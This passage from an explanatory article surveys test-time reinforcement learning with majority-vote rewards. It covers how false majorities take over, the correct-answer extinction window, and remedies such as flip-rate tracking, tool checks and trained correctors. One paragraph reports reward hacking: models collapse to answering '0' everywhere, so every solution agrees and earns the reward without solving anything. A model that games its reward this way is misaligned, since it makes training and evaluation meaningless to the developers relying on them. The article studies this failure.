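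Even so, the models did more than learn to repeat their first majority answers. After training, a single sample from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was over 20 points more accurate on AMC than a majority vote of 16 samples had been before training. As the model improves, its votes give better labels, and what it learns on one question can help on another. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark also raised its accuracy on others. On MATH-500, training on majority labels gave nearly the same accuracy as training on the correct answers to the same questions.

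### Right rewards from wrong labels

On AIME 2024, the majority labels from Qwen2.5-Math-7B were right only 37% of the time at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were right. Zuo and colleagues call the reason a "lucky hit". A wrong answer correctly gets a reward of 0 whenever it differs from the label, even if the label is also wrong.

Suppose a program draws ten solutions to the pencil problem, whose correct answer is 14.

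| Ten answers | Label | Right rewards | Wrong rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 seven times, 16 three times | 14 | 10 | 0 |
| 16 twice, 14 once, seven other answers once each | 16 | 7 | 3 |
| 16 seven times, 14 three times | 16 | 0 | 10 |

In the second row, the label is wrong, but the seven scattered answers correctly get a reward of 0. The only wrong rewards are the 1 given to each of the two solutions ending in 16 and the 0 given to the one ending in 14. When the label is wrong, if a share w of the samples gives the majority answer and a share c gives the correct one, the share of correct rewards is 1 − w − c. Rewards can therefore be very accurate for a weak model whose wrong answers vary widely. Before training, the most frequent answer accounted for only 16.6% of the model's samples. If w were 16.6% on every mislabeled question and c were close to 0, about 90% of all rewards would be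 correct, close to the reported 92%.

But this percentage counts every reward equally, and the rewards have different effects. Zuo and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the average reward for the same question from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. If a share f of the solutions earns the reward, each rewarded solution scores √((1 − f)/f) and each of the others scores −√(f/(1 − f)). In the second row of the table, seven of the ten rewards are right, but f is 0.2, so each solution ending in the wrong answer, 16, scores +2 and becomes more probable. Every other solution, including the correct one, scores −0.5 and becomes less probable.

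Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, point out that each rewarded solution gets a larger score when the majority is weaker. With 70% agreement, the score is only 0.65. However, an answer that wins with two votes out of ten may lose the next vote, so errors from an unlucky draw can partly cancel out over many passes. If the model's most probable answer is wrong, the errors recur in the same direction.

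A high share of correct rewards can also hide the most important errors. In *TRUER*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) checked the rewards while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on MATH-500. The share of correct rewards was 94.7% in the first 15 updates and 94.2% in the last 15, so the labels did not steadily improve. In the last 15 updates, 82% of the reward errors were rewards for wrong solutions.

### How a false majority takes over

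Shen and colleagues give the example of 32 solutions in which 18 share one wrong answer, ten are correct and four give other wrong answers. The majority vote rewards the 18, so under GRPO each of them scores +0.88 and each correct solution scores −1.13. If the true answer had been the label, each correct solution would have scored +1.48.

Suppose, as a simplification, that each round of training doubles the odds of the rewarded answer and lowers all the others in proportion.

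| Rounds | Wrong majority answer | Correct answer | Chance that 32 samples include a correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 31% | over 99% |
| 1 | 72% | 20% | over 99% |
| 3 | 91% | 6% | 88% |
| 5 | 98% | 2% | 42% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.05% | 2% |

At first, almost every batch contains correct solutions, but the vote penalises them and they later become rare. Once all 32 solutions give the same wrong answer, training on the question no longer changes the model, and only what it learns from other questions can change that answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that training with a reward that favours the model's most probable answer drives that answer's probability towards 1, whether it is right or wrong.

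Wang, Wang and colleagues recorded this process when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025, where nearly all the majority labels were wrong. The agreement rate rose throughout training and approached 100%, while accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. With the same reward, the model's accuracy on 1,351 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, fell from 39.5% to 10.9%, but the 7-billion-parameter version improved from 72.4% to 76.1%.

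A model can also earn the reward without solving the problems. On two larger sets of mathematics problems, *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that training on the majority answer briefly improved accuracy, which then fell to nearly zero. The reward quickly reached its maximum and the solutions became short. In one example, the reasoning steps were correct, but the model put "0" in the answer box. If every solution to every question ends in 0, agreement is perfect and every solution earns the reward. This kind of collapse can happen even if the model didn't initially favor a wrong answer to any particular question.

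### The correct-answer extinction window

Average accuracy can rise while a model gets worse on some questions. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) therefore tracked individual problems as three models trained. Across the runs in their main summary, 44.5% of the problems were solvable from the start and remained so. The models got worse on another 21.6% and learned only 0.7% from scratch.

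The "extinction window" is the early period of training in which the correct answer still competes for the majority. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, the correct answer at first received about 58% of the votes on problems that ended up degraded or had been wrong throughout, but almost none by the last third of training. Problems that degraded rarely recovered.

The ratio of 31 degraded problems to each learned one depends partly on the definitions. A problem counts as learned only if accuracy on it rises from below 15% to at least 50%, but as degraded if accuracy starts at 50% or more and falls by over 20 points. A problem whose accuracy rises from 40% to 100% counts as neither.

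Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. For Llama on MATH-500, Lin and colleagues report that accuracy fell on 53.8% of the problems, by an average of 63 points. These drops alone would lower overall accuracy by about 34 points, and no large group of problems improved. Yet test accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. In runs by Wang, Wang and colleagues with the same model and benchmark, the trained model still solved about 90% of the problems that its majority answer had solved before training. The loss of correct minority answers is well supported, but its extent is uncertain.

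The flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one training step to the next, may give early warning that training is failing, and it can be computed without known answers. Lin and colleagues found that it rose early in training and then dropped before accuracy did. On MATH-500, 41.1% of Llama's samples were correct while the flip rate was high, compared with 3.3% after it collapsed. But the flip rate also falls when votes settle on correct answers, so a low value alone isn't enough to tell whether training has succeeded or failed.

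### What predicts success or collapse

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) states that progress requires the majority vote to be more accurate than a single sample at each step. This advantage disappears as agreement among the samples approaches 100%, so improvement from this source is limited even when nothing goes wrong.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared majority voting with other rewards that a model derives from its own outputs, such as confidence in each token. All of these rewards sharpened the model's initial preferences. Accuracy rose and then fell with every method, and when it fell depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched correctness. Better settings could delay the collapse but not prevent it.

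He et al. test a model by training it on its own reward and counting the steps until it collapses, a number they call the Model Collapse Step. Models that take more steps to collapse also gain more from reinforcement learning with known answers, so a short run of the test can help developers choose a model before they pay for that training in full.

They also found that training on small, specialised datasets avoided collapse, even when all the initial majority answers were wrong. They consider test-time training a fairly safe use of the method. The AIME 2025 run by Wang, Wang and colleagues is a counterexample, since it collapsed even though it trained on only 30 problems. A small dataset may limit the damage to other skills, but it does not correct wrong labels.

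The gain from training also depends on how much the model already knows about the subject. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest problems and by 17 on the hardest.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, studied three kinds of weak training signal: very few questions, partly wrong labels and rewards from the model itself. The best predictor of improvement was how long the reward kept rising during training. With eight mathematics questions and correct labels, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to come within 1% of its maximum reward, and its MATH-500 accuracy rose by 29.7 points in that time. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had apparently memorised the training answers, reached that point in 55 steps and gained 10.8 points.

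Llama saturated because its written steps supported its final answers less well than Qwen's did. Rahman and colleagues call this support reasoning faithfulness. Too little variety was not the cause, since Llama's outputs were more varied than Qwen's. Fine-tuning a Llama base model on written reasoning before reinforcement learning let it improve under all three kinds of weak signal, while fine-tuning on final solutions alone did not.

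These results seem to conflict with those of Zuo and colleagues, whose Llama models improved on every mathematics test, but Zuo and colleagues tested the models on the same questions used for training, while Rahman and colleagues used new ones. Rahman and colleagues also cite work in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes helped as much as correct ones. A gain after training on majority answers therefore doesn't prove that those answers were informative. Testing that would require a comparison with random rewards.

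### Remedies that use only the model's own outputs

The example with 18 wrong solutions, ten correct ones and four others is a useful test for remedies because the wrong answer has a clear lead but some solutions are correct. The last column of the table shows when the ten correct solutions would earn a reward.

| Remedy | Information beyond the vote count | Reward for the ten correct solutions |
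|---|---|---|
| Draw more samples | None | Only after an unlikely draw |
| Make smaller updates on close votes | None | Only after an unlikely draw |
| Reward only clear majorities | Token-level uncertainty, used for penalties | None, because the wrong answer's lead is clear |
| Track changes in the majority answer | Earlier votes on the question | A small one, if the majority has been changing |
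| Compare the solutions as a graph | Similar reasoning and the model's confidence | If they are similar and confident enough |
| Reword the question | The model's answers to another wording | If the correct answer wins there |
| Run the reasoning as code | The output of a program | If enough of them pass and few wrong ones do |
| Train a corrector | Known answers to other questions | If it rejects the wrong answer and accepts theirs |

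The first two remedies only make the majority vote more stable. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that 64 samples gave more stable labels than 16, and designed a training method that makes more cautious updates when agreement is low. It also stores solutions from questions on which all samples once agreed, and trains on them again if a later majority contradicts them. In 24 of 30 combinations of model and test, it matched or beat the best of three other methods. On the MMLU-Pro questions, it raised the smallest model from 39.5% to 45.3%, whereas the plain majority vote had caused a steep fall. But on AIME 2025 it collapsed like the others, as expected, because it treats high agreement as reliable even when the majority answer is wrong.

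Yan and colleagues instead give a positive reward only if the leading answer has at least 37.5% of the samples and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. They also penalise an answer if it has less than 12.5% of the samples and its solutions show above-average uncertainty in their token probabilities. The penalty assumes that a program can recognise an implausible answer more reliably than a correct one. In the earlier ten-sample example, 16 won with two votes, so it would get no positive reward. The wrong answer in the 32-sample example would still be rewarded because it has 56% of the votes and leads by 25 percentage points.

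With 32 samples per question, the method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average over five tests from 41.6% to 49.3%. Most of the difference came from Minerva, on which the plain vote broke down during training. Without Minerva, the averages are 48.4% and 51.2%. The two methods performed about equally on GPQA Diamond, where false majorities are often strong.

TTRL-Guard, by Lin and colleagues, uses the flip rate. While a question's majority answer keeps changing, the program reduces the reward for that answer and gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes. If the majority answer later stops changing, the program skips some of the updates for that question. Average accuracy over four mathematics tests rose from 24.1% to 29.2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. The method works best when initial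 accuracy is between about 30% and 70%. Below that range, there are too few correct minority answers to protect.

*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that reducing dozens of sampled solutions to one winning answer discards useful information, so it bases the reward on the whole distribution of answers. Its proof shows that the vote can't contain more information about correctness than the solutions do, but not that a program can recover the lost information without knowing any correct answers.

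Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, build a graph in which each solution is a point and solutions with the same answer are connected. The connection is stronger if their reasoning uses similar wording and if the model gave both a high probability. A repeated calculation then shifts weight towards solutions with strong connections until one group dominates, and that group supplies the label. Before confidence is taken into account, n correct solutions can beat a larger group of m wrong ones only if

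c > c′ × (m − 1)/(n − 1)

where c and c′ are the typical strengths of the connections within the correct and the wrong group. With ten correct and 18 wrong solutions, the correct group's connections have to be about 1.9 times as strong. With eight against 24, the factor is 3.3. Similar wording alone will seldom make that much difference, so the method relies on the model's confidence, which is often a weak guide within a question.

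Across 42 combinations of model and test, the graph method improved accuracy by an average of 21.7 points, compared with 20.4 for the plain vote. It also reached the plain vote's final accuracy in 54% to 70% fewer training steps. Its largest advantage was 7.5 points, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GPQA Diamond. The plain vote lowered accuracy from 23.5% to 21.2% in that case, while the graph method raised it to 28.7%. A vote weighted by confidence, without the graph, reached 36.2% with the same model and test, which conflicts with the claim that confidence and the graph depend on each other.

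Rewording the question adds a little more evidence that an answer is correct, though a mistake the model repeats on the reworded question still earns the reward. *Co-rewarding* combines agreement on the original question with agreement on a reworded version, and in its own experiments training stayed stable after training on the plain vote had collapsed. In tests by Wang, Wang and colleagues on small benchmarks, the method beat the plain vote in only two of 30 combinations.

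### Remedies that bring in outside evidence

In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Liao, Röhrich and colleagues use a language model to turn each solution's reasoning into a short Python program. The solution passes if the program's output matches the solution's final answer. A solution that passes counts as more than one vote, while one that fails counts as one. If all ten correct solutions in the 32-sample example passed and all the wrong ones failed, counting each pass as two votes would make the correct answer win by 20 votes to 18.

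| Model | Plain vote, average of three tests | With tool checks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.8% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.9% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | 67.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 21.5% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 35.4% | 38.2% |

The largest relative gain, 31.6%, was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B went from 15.8% to 20.8%. That is only one or two more problems out of 30, but all five averages rose.

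Running code gives reliable evidence about calculations but less about whether the solution answers the question. If a solution to the pencil problem leaves out the teachers' share and the program copies that reasoning, both return 16 and the wrong solution passes. The check can catch the omission only if the model includes the teachers' share when it writes the program.

Shen and colleagues train a corrector on a separate set of questions with known answers. It learns to score a solution to a given question from 0 to 9, with extra training weight on wrong majority answers and correct minority ones. They then freeze the corrector and use it while another model trains on new questions. If the leading answer scores at least 5, it becomes the label. Otherwise, the corrector checks the runner-up. If neither answer passes, no solution earns a reward.

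On 92,160 solutions to MATH-500 problems, the correction reduced the number of wrong rewards from 5,100 to 3,365. Rewards for wrong solutions fell by 73%, but more correct solutions went unrewarded. Training on the corrected rewards led to higher final accuracy than training on the plain majority vote in all nine combinations of model, test and corrector. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, it closed about two-thirds of the gap to training with known answers, but that gap was only slightly more than one percentage point.

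Part of the benefit comes from the corrector's own ability. When Qwen3-1.7B trained on AMC problems, a corrector of the same size raised accuracy by 1.0 point over the plain vote, and a 4-billion-parameter corrector raised it by 3.3. On AIME 2024, the gains were 1.3 and 4.6 points. In one comparison, training the corrector on known answers reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted from 52% to 18%.

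A corrector trained only on MATH problems also worked to some extent on AMC problems, raising the share of correct rewards from 61.5% to 89.5% when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on them. But more accurate rewards did not always bring a model close to the accuracy it could reach by training with known answers. On MATH-500, the same Llama model reached 73.6% with corrected rewards, even though 96% of those rewards were right, compared with 83.7% with known answers. When the corrector keeps rejecting both leading answers to a question, the model gets no reward for any solution and may never learn to answer it.
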